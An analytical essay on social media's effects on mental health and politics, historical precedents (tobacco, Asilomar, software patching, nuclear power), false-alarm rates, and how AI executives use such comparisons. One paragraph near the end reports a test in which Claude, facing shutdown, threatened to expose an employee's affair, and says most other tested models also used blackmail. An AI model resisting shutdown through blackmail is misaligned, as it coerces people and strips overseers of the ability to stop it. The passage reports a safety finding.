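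Suppose Instagram lowers the mood of one user in twenty by 0.8 standard deviations and has no effect on the rest. That harm would be about three times as large as the benefit of a typical psychological intervention. The average effect across all users would be 0.04 standard deviations, almost exactly what Allcott and colleagues measured. The average could also be the same if everyone felt very slightly worse, or if benefits to some users partly offset large harms to others. An experiment cannot directly distinguish these cases, because nobody can both leave Instagram and stay on it during the same six weeks.

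Harm to a small share of users can still affect many people. Facebook had 231 million monthly users in the United States in late 2020, according to *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023). If one in a thousand of them were seriously harmed, that would be 231,000 people.

Researchers look for such minorities by splitting their samples. In the 2020 election experiment, leaving Instagram improved the mood of women aged 18 to 24 by 0.111 standard deviations, and the estimates for all other groups were less than half as large. Allcott and colleagues had not planned this comparison, and the differences between the groups fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, so the finding is worth testing in another study but is too weak to support a firm conclusion. At the colleges, the harm was greatest among students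 whose age, sex and other fixed characteristics predicted a high risk of mental illness. Those students also had more diagnoses of depression and took more antidepressants after Facebook arrived, which is harder to dismiss than a change in survey answers.

Other evidence on vulnerable users is less consistent. The experiment published in 2020 found larger gains among people who started in a worse mood, but the much larger one published in 2025 found no significant difference between such people and other participants. The deactivation experiments recruited adults, while the argument over social media is largely about children.

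Given these averages, any severe harm to the people studied over a few weeks must have been uncommon or roughly balanced by benefits. Longer exposure could still have larger effects, as Braghieri and colleagues found over the first few semesters.

### What ranking does to feeds and to politics

Deactivating an account removes friends, photographs and advertisements along with the ranking of posts. To isolate the effect of ranking, researchers working with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, changed people's feeds during the 2020 US election. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), Andrew Guess and colleagues gave consenting users a feed with the newest posts first. These users spent much less time on the platforms. On Facebook they saw almost half as much uncivil content, but the share of posts from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds,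 according to *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023). After three months they were no less polarised than other users, no better informed and no more likely to vote. A parallel experiment removed reshared posts from the feed, which reduced political news and content from untrustworthy sources but did not measurably change polarisation.

Nyhan and colleagues tested whether social media polarises people by surrounding them with others who agree with them. They reduced the share of posts from politically like-minded sources shown to 23,377 Facebook users from about 54 per cent to 36 per cent. None of their eight measures of attitudes changed detectably, and the experiment was large enough to rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more. This may be partly because politics made up only about 7 per cent of what the median user saw.

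These results are strong evidence that a few months of a ranked feed does not make American adults more extreme. They are weaker evidence about the effects of using one for a decade, or of changing everyone's feed in a country at once. As Iyer notes, people with a chronological feed still saw posts from friends whose own feeds Facebook ranked. If ranking had already changed what politicians and newspapers published, turning it off for a few thousand readers would not reverse that change.

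The chronological-feed study also had a problem with its comparison group. Around the election, Meta made 63 emergency changes to its ordinary feed, known as "break glass" measures. Five social scientists objected in a letter published in the journal Science in September 2024 that the study had not taken these changes into account, according to Tech Policy Press' *We Know a Little About Meta's Break Glass Measures*. Some of the changes were meant to reduce false claims of voter fraud, so the ranked feed in the experiment may have contained less misinformation than usual. This criticism mainly affects the finding about untrustworthy sources. Meta told the journal's editor that it had been open about the measures. Michael Wagner, a professor who monitored the collaboration, said that Facebook had disclosed the changes publicly but that the researchers had not discussed them widely, Courthouse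 News reports. Wagner called the studies rigorous, though he also thought Meta had set the agenda in ways that reduced the researchers' independence.

Newer studies have examined which content ranking systems promote. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) reports an experiment in which giving extra weight to active engagement raised clicks on extreme content by about 20 per cent. People with extreme views react more often, which pushes the items they like up the list, and readers with more moderate views then click on whatever is at the top. This effect doesn't depend on the system discovering any individual's taste for extremism.

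Ziv Epstein, Michael Bernstein and colleagues compared X users' feeds with what those users say they care about. According to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), they recruited 715 American users in September and October 2024, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. Participants filled in a standard psychological questionnaire covering 19 values, such as tolerance, dominance and hedonism. They also installed a browser extension that recorded both their "Following" feed (posts from accounts they had chosen) and the algorithmic "For You" feed.

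Posts from the accounts people followed matched their stated values, but X's algorithm was more likely to amplify posts that conflicted with those values. The researchers traced much of this to replies, since people mostly like and repost what they agree with but often reply to argue. Replies were only 6.8 per cent of interactions, yet they seemed to have a disproportionate influence on what X showed next. This feedback loop was stronger for Democrats, and Epstein doesn't know whether that is because X carries more right-wing material or because Democrats argue with it more.

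An audit in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) found a similar imbalance. The For You feed showed left-leaning users 80 per cent more toxic content than the Following feed did, with no significant difference for right-leaning users. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues, 2025), an earlier and smaller study of X, re-ranked people's own feeds by the values they had chosen. The new order had almost no relation to X's, averaging 0.06 on a scale where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation.

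The X study was observational, so it cannot show that the mismatch made anyone worse off. Some contact with opposing views is probably good for people, and Epstein himself worries that a feed built on stated values could become an echo chamber. Still, the finding undermines the common defence that engagement ranking merely gives users what they want. In Stanford University's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage* (2026), Bernstein argues that platforms misread angry engagement as a desire for more content like it.

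### What the companies knew

Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, responded to the study by saying that the company had known about the problem. He wrote that people's angry replies were causing them to see more of what had angered them, so X gave its reply predictor a fifteenfold boost for posts by friends. He says this cut "ragebait" by roughly 90 per cent. No outsider has publicly confirmed the figure, but if it is roughly right, a single change of weights removed most of a harm that users had put up with for years.

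Meta's record is longer because Frances Haugen, a former product manager, copied internal documents and gave them to the Wall Street Journal. In September 2021, the Journal's Georgia Wells, Jeff Horwitz and Deepa Seetharaman reported on the company's research into Instagram and teenagers. A 2019 slide read, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." According to a March 2020 presentation, Instagram made 32 per cent of girls who felt bad about their bodies feel worse.

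Meta, then still called Facebook, replied that the figure applied only to girls who already had such problems, not to all teenage girls. It said that on eleven of the survey's twelve issues, more of the girls who were struggling said Instagram made things better than said it made them worse, and that some of the research had involved only about 40 teenagers. These are fair objections to the evidence of harm, and asking people what caused their unhappiness is a poor way to find out. But the documents are much better evidence that the company foresaw harm. By 2019 its own staff had named a specific danger to a specific group, close to the one that stood out in the large experiment published six years later.

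The company did take limited action. In May 2021 it let users hide the number of likes on posts, although its own tests had found little effect on well-being. After the Journal's reports, it paused work on a version of Instagram for children under 13.

Court filings made public in November 2025 describe another internal study, code-named Mercury. In 2020, Meta and the survey firm Nielsen tested what happened when people stopped using Facebook for a week. Participants reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta ended the project and did not publish the result. School districts suing the company accuse it of hiding the evidence, while its spokesman, Andy Stone, said Meta ended the project because the method was flawed. Participants who had read bad news about Facebook might indeed have expected to feel better without it, but Meta could have published the result with that caveat,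 particularly since Allcott and colleagues had already found a small effect in the same direction.

In 2018 Facebook changed how it ranked posts in its feed to favour what it called meaningful social interactions, giving more weight to active responses such as comments. According to the Journal's reporting on the documents, employees warned that publishers and political parties were turning to outrage because it did well under the new formula. Facebook later removed part of the formula for political and health posts, but Mark Zuckerberg resisted wider changes that would have reduced interactions.

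So Meta had warnings and was able to change its product, as its emergency measures in 2020 also showed. It is less clear what drawbacks a good remedy would have had. A chronological feed sharply reduced use and showed people more content from untrustworthy sources. Narrower changes may have much smaller drawbacks. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues cite early evidence that moving anti-democratic posts down the feed had no measurable effect on engagement.

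### The verdicts of 2026

In March 2026, two American juries found against Meta within a day of each other. The first, in a case brought by state prosecutors in New Mexico, found that the company's platforms harm children's mental health and safety, and set a penalty of $375 million. The second, in Los Angeles, sided with a 20-year-old woman, known in court as KGM or Kaley, who said she had become addicted to social media as a child and that it had worsened her mental health.

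The Los Angeles jury found that Meta and Google's YouTube were negligent and that their negligence was a "substantial factor" in harming her. It awarded $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million as punishment, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). TikTok and Snap, the owner of Snapchat, had settled with her before the trial for undisclosed sums. Section 230 shields platforms from claims over users' posts, so her lawyers focused on design, including endless feeds and videos that play automatically.

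The judge, Carolyn Kuhl, refused in early June to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. Meta filed notice of appeal on 7 July, and Google said YouTube would appeal too. Meta also said it would appeal in New Mexico. It argues that teenage mental health is "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app". Thousands of similar lawsuits are pending, and the Los Angeles verdict could influence them.

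In their experiment, Allcott and colleagues estimated an average effect on thousands of adults, whereas the Los Angeles jury had to decide what happened to one person, using her history and the testimony about it. Both findings can be right. If social media seriously harms a small minority, its average effect will be small, and some members of that minority will be able to prove their cases. But we can't infer the size of the minority from one verdict, because plaintiffs are not a random sample of users.

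Courts and scientists also set different standards of proof. In an American civil case, the plaintiff usually has to show that her claim is more likely true than not. Researchers who require a p-value below 0.05 are limiting how often they report effects that don't exist. A result that misses this threshold, like the corrected one for Instagram, doesn't show that harm is unlikely. A jury also has to decide on the evidence available, while scientists can wait for a better study. RealClearHealth's *The Case Against Social Media 'Addiction'* argues that lawmakers are treating a disputed concept as settled science, and a verdict for one plaintiff doesn't resolve that dispute.

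Negligence is also a judgement about whether a company took reasonable care, given the risks it could have foreseen. The verdict therefore bears more directly on whether the companies should have acted than on how much harm social media does in general. A settlement establishes neither, since a company may pay just to avoid the cost and risk of a trial.

### If the sceptics are right about harm

If further research confirms the sceptics' view that social media has had little effect on most people's mental health or politics, an AI developer could no longer justify holding back a product by saying that social media caused a mental health crisis. It would need evidence about the product itself, and would also have to consider what people lose by waiting. Similarly, Braghieri and colleagues acknowledge that Facebook's benefits, such as cheap contact with distant friends, might outweigh the harm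 they found.

The case for measuring effects early would be as strong as before. Two decades after Facebook reached its first colleges, economists still disagree about its effects there, largely because the company chose the order of the colleges for commercial reasons. If it had randomly ordered the colleges it was ready to serve, comparisons between colleges with and without Facebook would have been far more reliable, at almost no cost. A developer that releases a product in stages can still randomize who gets it first. It can also decide beforehand which vulnerable groups to study and recruit enough people from each to detect an effect, so that researchers don't have to rely on subgroups identified afterwards.

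The X study gives developers a reason to ask users what they want and to compare the answers with what the product learns from their behaviour. A company that only wants satisfied customers needs to know when the two differ, even if the difference harms no one.

AI developers should study whether their products cause harm, even though Meta's internal studies became evidence against it. A cautious lawyer might advise against such research, but a company that never looks for harm will have no findings of its own to set against a plaintiff's expert. The 2020 election project offers a better model, because the academics had the final say over the analysis and Meta could not block publication. Developers can easily fix its main weakness by giving outside researchers a dated record of every change made to the product during an experiment.

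## What tobacco, nuclear power and other older technologies show

After Frances Haugen released Meta's internal research in 2021, American senators compared the company to cigarette makers. Dario Amodei has warned that AI developers could end up like cigarette and opioid companies, which knew of dangers and did not talk about them. People who start from the histories of other technologies give developers different advice.

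### Tobacco and opioids

In 1950, studies in Britain and the United States linked smoking to lung cancer. In December 1953, the heads of the largest American cigarette companies met in New York and sought help from a public relations firm. The next month they published a statement in more than 400 newspapers, saying they believed their products were not harmful to health and promising to fund research. In 1963 the top lawyer at Brown & Williamson wrote privately that nicotine was addictive and that the company was therefore selling an addictive drug. Yet in 1994 the heads of seven tobacco companies told Congress under oath that they did not believe nicotine was addictive.

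In 1998 the largest tobacco companies agreed to pay 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years. In 2006 a federal judge, Gladys Kessler, ruled that the industry had deceived the public for decades. The US Surgeon General estimated in 2014 that smoking had killed more than 20 million Americans over the previous fifty years.

The industry also influenced what counted as expert opinion. In 1998 Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero examined 106 review articles on second-hand smoke. They found that 94 per cent of authors with ties to the tobacco industry concluded that it was not harmful, compared with 13 per cent of other authors. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a 2013 study of warnings said to be mistaken, Hansen and Tickner cite this work as evidence that some companies deliberately create doubt. They found that critics had listed the link between second-hand smoke and lung cancer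 as a baseless scare, although the risk is real.

Purdue Pharma launched the painkiller OxyContin in 1996, stating on the label that the pill's slow release was believed to make abuse less likely. Sales rose from $48 million that year to almost $1.1 billion in 2000. In 2007 an affiliate of Purdue pleaded guilty to misbranding the drug, admitting that staff, intending to mislead, had promoted it as less addictive than other opioids. The company and three executives paid more than $600 million. In 2010 Purdue replaced the pill with one that was harder to crush and inject. The economists William Evans, Ethan Lieber and Patrick Power later estimated that additional heroin deaths offset all the deaths this prevented, because people who were already dependent switched to heroin.

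These histories support a duty for AI developers to tell users about evidence of harm, which Purdue kept from doctors. They offer much less guidance for a developer that does not yet know whether its product is harmful. A duty to disclose also doesn't settle whether to sell the product at all. Opioids relieve severe pain, so a doctor who knew the true risk of addiction could still have prescribed OxyContin to a patient dying of cancer.

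### The Asilomar conference

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different species and grow it in bacteria, a technique called recombinant DNA. The biochemist Paul Berg planned to put genes from a monkey tumour virus into a bacterium that lives in the human gut, but postponed the experiment when colleagues asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped. In July 1974, although nobody had yet fallen ill, he and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to put off certain experiments of this kind.

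About 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed to replace the pause with graded precautions. Riskier experiments required more secure laboratories, and many experiments also required weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. *AI Regulation and Capitalist Growth* (Kulothungan, Mohan and Gupta, 2025) notes that laboratories around the world adopted these procedures, which made later government rules easier to follow. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much American research, issued binding guidelines for its grant holders in 1976. It began to relax them within about three years, as tests and experience suggested that the organisms were much less dangerous than feared. In 1982 American regulators approved human insulin made by modified bacteria.

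Asilomar shows that researchers can stop their own work before any harm occurs and resume it without losing the benefits. The pause was short and covered only some experiments. It also concerned a question that biologists could study, which was whether the bacteria would survive and spread. Berg and his colleagues had advantages that AI developers lack. The field was small, few companies had money at stake yet, and the NIH could withhold grants from anyone who broke the rules. If one AI company pauses, its competitors can keep working and take its customers.

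The good outcome is also hard to interpret, because the precautions may have prevented an accident or there may have been little to prevent. Later evidence favours the second explanation, but the scientists could not have known that in 1974. Given what they knew, a delay of months was a small sacrifice for the chance to find out more.

### Software sold first and patched later

Software companies routinely release products with flaws and correct them afterwards. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, a 2026 essay on the blog Windows on Theory, explains that developers have little financial incentive to prevent these flaws. New features bring in money, while a security bug costs the developer nothing until somebody exploits it, and even then other people often bear the cost. TeX, Donald Knuth's typesetting program, is a rare exception. Knuth stopped adding features in 1990 and has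 only fixed bugs since, and the program is now nearly free of them, but few companies could survive without adding features.

Patching has improved with practice. After worms spread through Microsoft's products in 2001, Bill Gates told his staff to put security ahead of new features, and the company halted most work on Windows for about two months to look for flaws. Since 2003 it has issued fixes on a set day each month.

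But a patch protects only the people who install it. In March 2017 Microsoft published a fix for a serious flaw in Windows. Two months later, attackers used the flaw to spread WannaCry, a program that locks files and demands payment, to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. Hospitals in England had to cancel an estimated 19,000 appointments. The essay points out that hospitals and city halls often cannot afford staff to keep their systems up to date.

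Fixing problems afterwards therefore works tolerably well when somebody notices the failure, the maker can correct it quickly, the correction reaches everyone, and the damage in the meantime is bearable. A developer that runs a chatbot on its own servers can fix problems more easily than Microsoft could, because it can change the model for every user at once, but a developer that has published a model's weights is in a worse position than Microsoft was, because it cannot change the copies other people hold. In either case, a patch cannot undo a large theft of data or a death.

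The essay predicts that AI will help with the weak point in this strategy. If AI makes coding very cheap, companies will no longer have to choose between features and fixes, and a small charity could have software agents installing patches day and night. The essay also warns that attackers may adopt AI sooner than defenders, which could make the strategy less safe at first.

### Nuclear power

Before the first major accident at an American nuclear plant, experts' estimates of the danger varied widely. Hansen and Tickner cite the 1975 Rasmussen report, which put the chance of an accident like the one at Three Mile Island at between 1 in 250 and 1 in 25,000 per reactor per year. With seventy reactors, roughly the number in the United States at the end of the decade, that means anywhere from one accident every three and a half years to one every 350 years. The Three Mile Island accident happened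 in Pennsylvania in March 1979, when part of a reactor core melted but little radiation escaped.

The explosion at Chernobyl in April 1986 was far worse. About thirty workers and firefighters died within months, and in 2005 a group of United Nations agencies estimated that radiation could eventually kill up to 4,000 of the most heavily exposed people. Soviet engineers had found in 1983 that lowering the control rods, which should shut the reactor down, could briefly increase its power, but they did not properly warn the operators. At Fukushima in Japan, three reactors melted down in March 2011 after a tsunami cut off their cooling. The plant's owner had calculated three years earlier that a wave of more than 15 metres was possible, but had not built defences against one. Both cases support the lesson from tobacco that people need to hear about a danger in time to act on it.

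But closing nuclear plants also harms people. After Fukushima, Germany shut about half of its nuclear capacity. In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, a 2019 working paper, Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha used hourly power plant data to estimate how each plant would have run if the reactors had stayed open. Coal plants and imported electricity had replaced most of the lost nuclear power. The economists estimated that the extra air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year. At that rate, the policy would cause more deaths in four years than the United Nations estimate for Chernobyl. The deaths made up most of the policy's estimated cost of $12 billion a year, which far exceeded even high estimates of what Germany had saved by avoiding accident risk and waste storage.

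All these figures come from models, since individual deaths can't be traced to a reactor closure. They also depend on what replaced nuclear power. If Germany had closed coal plants first and had enough wind and solar power to replace its reactors, far fewer people would have died.

Scientific American's *The Rise of Nuclear Fear* claims that fear of nuclear power led to a reliance on coal that has killed hundreds of thousands of people. This overstates the role of fear in the United States. Hansen and Tickner report that by late 1975, more than three years before Three Mile Island, American utilities had deferred 122 of 191 planned or unfinished reactors and cancelled nine. Borrowing had become expensive, and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than expected. Hansen and Tickner argue that critics judged nuclear power too narrowly, by looking at accidents and ignoring waste and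 expense, but their own account is also incomplete because it does not estimate how many people died from burning coal instead.

The European Environment Agency's *Costs, justice and innovation* quotes an earlier report's observation that the costs of prevention are usually visible and immediate, while the costs of doing nothing are vague and arrive later. The reverse was true of nuclear power in Germany, where a meltdown would have been front-page news while the deaths from coal smoke were scattered and anonymous. The lesson for an AI developer considering whether to delay a release is to count what people lose while they wait and, above all, to ask what they will use instead. If a company withholds a medical chatbot, some of the people who wanted it will see a doctor, some will use a rival's less careful product, and some will get no advice at all.

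### Nuclear history in research on AI

Researchers have drawn lessons for AI from nuclear weapons at least as much as from nuclear power. Hatz searched academic databases and the web for works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for AI governance. She sorted the 43 she selected into four topics: the early years of a new technology, rivalry between states, international institutions, and safety regulation within a country.

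The philosopher Toby Ord studied how Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. He concludes that a leading laboratory can't count on secrecy to keep its lead. A developer that plans to leave its safety research until just before it builds a very powerful system will therefore have little time for it, because rivals will be close behind. Stafford and colleagues modelled a race between developers and found that spending on safety can increase the danger if it encourages them to deploy immature systems sooner.

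Work on nuclear plants offers more practical advice. Wasil and colleagues recommend a rule from nuclear regulation that puts the burden of proof on the operator, who must show that risks stay below a limit set in advance. Ortega suggests that developers decide beforehand which kinds of event they will report as incidents.

Writers on AI often cite the failure of the Baruch Plan as a warning. In 1946 the United States proposed that an international body control atomic technology, and the Soviet Union rejected the plan. Boudreaux and colleagues argue that Soviet leaders saw it as an attempt to make American dominance permanent, and that rivals will likewise reject any AI agreement that preserves one country's lead. Competing companies may be just as suspicious of a pause proposed by the market leader.

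According to Hatz, the comparison is weakest when people try to copy nuclear institutions. Many have proposed an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. But inspectors can track uranium because it is a physical material, while software is easy to copy and changes quickly. Private companies lead AI development, whereas governments controlled the early nuclear programmes. Governments also disagree about how dangerous AI is, and no event has yet settled the question as Hiroshima did for nuclear weapons. Several authors propose controlling advanced chips instead, as the nearest equivalent to uranium, but chips are harder to detect, and controlling them cannot stop a model from spreading once somebody has released its weights.

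Hatz concludes that the comparison is still useful because it supplies concepts, warnings and ambitious ideas, even if AI does not closely resemble nuclear weapons. Her method makes that conclusion more likely because she left out works that made no recommendations for AI. A historian who studied nuclear weapons and decided that they had nothing to teach AI developers would probably not have been in her sample.

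### How often are warnings false?

Histories of disaster are selective in a similar way. When people ignore a true warning, the victims and their lawyers make sure that others remember it. A false alarm is easy to confuse with a true warning that people acted on in time, because neither leaves victims of the danger it predicted. Programmers spent years correcting the "millennium bug", a fault in how computers stored dates, and when little went wrong on 1 January 2000, many people decided that the warnings had been false.

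The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, published in 2001, presents fourteen histories of hazards, most of them about warnings that people ignored, such as those about asbestos. Its twelve lessons include monitoring health and the environment over the long term, comparing a new technology with the alternatives, and acting on reasonable grounds for concern instead of waiting for ever more analysis. Maynard, in a review of the same title, thought the report was meant to encourage regulators to use the precautionary principle, the idea that they should not wait for proof of harm before acting. He thought some of the ignored warnings were clear and others less so.

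The agency calls all fourteen cases false negatives, meaning that warnings existed and nobody acted. The editors invited industry representatives to suggest false alarms but found none strong enough to include. According to edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*, they named the millennium bug as a case to examine later.

For the second volume of *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), Hansen and Tickner collected 88 cases that critics had described as needless regulation and checked each against the scientific literature. They counted a case as a false alarm only if a regulator had acted on the suspected risk and later evidence had shown with high confidence that the risk was not real. Four of the 88 cases met both conditions.

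| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Second-hand smoke and lung cancer |
| Science has not settled it | 32 | Mobile phones and brain tumours |
| No regulator acted | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics looked at only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could create another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

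One of the four was the American campaign against swine flu. In January 1976 twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain resembling the one that had killed tens of millions of people in 1918 and 1919, and one of them died. President Gerald Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. One member of the government's advisory committee suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of an epidemic, but the committee never properly discussed the idea. Officials thought that distributing the vaccine would take too long if they waited. About 40 million people had been vaccinated when reports of a rare nerve disease among them stopped the campaign, and the flu never came back. An advocate of speed could cite the campaign as a false alarm about a virus, while an advocate of caution could cite it as a rushed release of a new product.

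### What the count can show

A summary of the 2013 report, carried by PreventionWeb, called precaution "nearly always beneficial" and cited the four cases out of 88. The count does not support that conclusion, because Hansen and Tickner started from complaints about excessive regulation and measured how often those complaints were right. Measuring how often precaution is a mistake would require a representative sample of precautionary decisions, including those that nobody complained about.

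The definition also keeps the number of false alarms low. In an opinion piece published by Cambridge Network, the Scientific Alliance objects that an alarm counts as false only if a regulator acted on it, and that "high confidence" is a subjective judgement. The MMR vaccine scare is not among the four, although parents who refused the vaccine left their children exposed to measles. OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2 could not have counted either, whatever the later evidence showed, because no regulator ordered it. Most precautions that AI developers take are also voluntary.

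When the classification first appeared in a journal, Louis Anthony Cox criticised its criteria in *Regulatory False Positives* (2007). He argues that they label highly uncertain risks as "real", for example by treating a reported association as proof of cause, or a regulator's deliberately cautious assumption as fact. Such criteria could hide false alarms. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might sort the cases somewhat differently, but stand by their finding that genuine false alarms are rare. Even on their own figures, only 32 of the 88 cases could be clearly classed as real risks or false alarms, and four of those 32, or one in eight, were false alarms.

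Allan Mazur, a professor at Syracuse University, used a better sample. He went back to 31 alarms, dating from 1948 to 1971, from a list of public controversies over technology that Edward Lawless had published in 1977. The outcomes of many were still unknown then, so Lawless could not have chosen them for how they ended, though his list is biased in that it contains only alarms that became public controversies. Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms* reports that Mazur judged 18 of the alarms valid and 13 false (about 42 per cent). Valid warnings more often came from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution than from government officials or campaigners. The amount of publicity an alarm received made no difference to whether it was valid.

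A false alarm rate of 42 per cent can still justify acting on most warnings. Suppose that acting on a warning costs C and fully prevents the harm, and that ignoring a true warning costs H. If p is the probability that a warning is true, acting is worthwhile when

p × H > C

With Mazur's figures, p is 18/31, or about 0.58, so acting is worthwhile if the harm would cost more than about 1.7 times as much as the precaution. A cheap test of a chatbot before launch easily meets this condition, but a two-year halt to a useful medical product may not. The histories in *Late lessons from early warnings* are good evidence about how large H can be and how companies and governments come to ignore warnings, but they cannot be used to estimate p, because the editors chose the cases already knowing the outcomes.

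### Choosing a case can settle the argument

The same problem arises in a dispute about whether Europe or the United States regulates risks more cautiously. The political scientist David Vogel studied a set of cases in detail and concluded that Europe had overtaken America around 1990. Wiener, Swedlow and colleagues (2013), in *Better Ways to Study Regulatory Elephants*, defend a rival book, based partly on a sample of 100 risks, which found no large shift. The two sides swapped places as Vogel described on only five per cent of those risks. Both camps attribute their different conclusions mainly to how they chose their cases. Wiener and colleagues compare researchers who study only the most prominent cases to the blind men who each touch one part of an elephant and describe a different animal.

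Arguments about AI usually rest on far fewer than 100 cases, and often on one. Suppose a developer finds in testing that its finished model occasionally helps users break into computers. If its managers think of tobacco, they will publish the finding. If they think of Asilomar, they will hold the model back until they have studied the problem. Microsoft's history suggests releasing it with close monitoring and a team ready to fix problems, and Germany's suggests first working out what harm the delay would do. All four precedents are real, and the managers could pick whichever one supported the plan they already had.

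Facts about the model can narrow the choice. Software is a poor guide if the company intends to publish the weights, because it could not fix every copy. Asilomar is a poor guide if nobody can say what the company would study during the pause or what result would end it. The German case matters little if customers already have an equally good and safer product. The company can combine disclosure with any of the other three courses, though it would have to leave out details that could help an attacker.

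Developers could also give their successors better evidence than a handful of famous disasters. Lawless's list was useful to Mazur because Lawless wrote it before the outcomes were known. An AI company could do the same by recording every serious internal warning on the day someone raises it, along with the company's decision, and asking outsiders to judge the warnings five years later. The record would include false alarms and warnings that staff acted on in time, which are otherwise easily forgotten.

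## How AI developers talk about past technologies

The heads of AI companies compare AI to past technologies in front of senators, students and television audiences, and the comparisons they choose often help their company as well as their argument. When a chief executive warns that AI must not repeat the mistakes of social media, the remark is evidence only of how the speaker uses the comparison, not of what social media did. Since 2022, developers have cited past technologies to warn, reassure, ask for rules and set themselves apart from rivals, and one remark can serve several of these purposes.

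### Hassabis and Facebook's motto

Demis Hassabis has warned for years against moving too fast. "I would advocate not moving fast and breaking things," he told TIME in an interview that *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military* (Perrigo, 2025) dates to November 2022, a few weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. He compared some people in his field to experimenters who don't realise they are holding dangerous material. By urging competitors to be more careful, he also contrasted DeepMind with them.

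In Toronto on 24 October 2023, Demis Hassabis again objected to the Silicon Valley habit of breaking things "and then fixing them afterwards", according to Public Policy Forum's *Demis Hassabis on AI at ‘a pivotal moment in human history’* (2023). He also wanted an international body like the United Nations' climate panel to monitor AI.

In Athens on 12 September 2025, a moderator asked Hassabis to respond to the case of a young adult who died by suicide after using a rival company's chatbot as a therapist and friend. He said that Google was thinking carefully about such risks and that the industry should learn from social media. Windows Central's *Google DeepMind's CEO says AI could repeat the toxic pitfalls* credits him with a warning about addiction and division. But in the exchanges about social media that the Greek Prime Minister's Office published, Prime Minister Kyriakos Mitsotakis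 raised both concerns. Hassabis made the narrower complaint that feeds optimise only for the user's attention.

As a remedy, he proposed a personal AI assistant that would act in its user's interest and deal with all other algorithms on the user's behalf. He hoped consumers and markets would select for such assistants. Social media's history gives little support for that hope. A chronological feed sharply cut the time people spent on Facebook, so a company competing for that time had good reason to keep ranking posts by engagement.

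### The Senate hearing of May 2023

When Sam Altman testified to a Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023, senators treated social media as the precedent for AI. The chairman, Richard Blumenthal, said that Congress had "failed to meet the moment on social media" (Hendrix, 2023). Dick Durbin regretted that Congress had shielded online platforms from liability to help a new industry grow. Axios (2023) listed "social media regrets" first among the hearing's themes and predicted that the friendly mood might not last, as it had not for Mark Zuckerberg.

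In this version of the lesson, Congress is more at fault for acting late than companies are for what they built, so a company witness can easily accept it. Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, said that the AI era "cannot be another era of move fast and break things". She asked for rules on particular uses of AI and did not want a new agency. Altman wanted one that could license the most capable models, and cited the International Atomic Energy Agency as proof that countries can agree on common controls. Durbin said he could not recall large companies ever pleading with senators to regulate them.

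Both proposals suited the companies that made them. IBM sells to businesses and would have kept its freedom to develop the underlying technology, while a well-funded company such as OpenAI could afford a licensing process more easily than a small competitor. That does not make either proposal wrong. The social media precedent supported acting early, but it did not favour one proposal over the other, and each witness chose which action to recommend.

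Altman rejected the comparison with social media when discussing elections. Amy Klobuchar had asked ChatGPT for a tweet about long queues at a polling station, and it directed voters to an invented address. "This is not social media," Altman replied. He said that a person uses ChatGPT alone and can check or change the text, which reaches other people only through social networks or similar channels. The distinction is valid but limited, and the same objection applies to Sanders and Schneier's argument about virality. Altman's answer also left other companies responsible for the spread of whatever ChatGPT wrote.

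Nine days later Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called for "safety brakes" on AI systems that control critical infrastructure, and compared them to the brakes on lifts, school buses and high-speed trains. These precedents were unusual because they were examples of regulation that had worked.

### Amodei on cigarettes and opioids

Dario Amodei compared AI developers with cigarette and opioid companies to explain why Anthropic talks so much about what could go wrong. He was speaking to Anderson Cooper in an interview for CBS's *60 Minutes*, broadcast in November 2025. He concluded that a company that knows of a danger should talk about it. He also asked for rules in the interview, saying he was "deeply uncomfortable with these decisions being made by a few companies" (Rogelberg, 2025).

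The comparison with 1950s tobacco companies flatters Anthropic, because it discusses its product's dangers on national television. CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path* describes safety and transparency as the centre of the company's brand. It also reports unwelcome findings that Anthropic had made public. In one extreme test, researchers gave its model Claude control of an email account at a fictional company. Claude found that an employee was about to shut it down and threatened to expose his affair. Anthropic said that almost all the popular models it tested from other companies also resorted to blackmail, so the result did not make Claude look worse than its competitors. A more damaging disclosure came days before the broadcast, when Anthropic reported that hackers it believed to be backed by China were using Claude to spy on governments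 and companies.

### Reassuring precedents

At the 2023 hearing, Josh Hawley asked whether AI would turn out more like the printing press or the atom bomb. Altman told the senators that "it can be a printing press moment" if companies and government worked together. Later, when asked about political manipulation, he compared AI to Photoshop. He said edited images had fooled people for a while, until they learned to be suspicious, but that AI would be like that "on steroids" and would also need regulation and public education.

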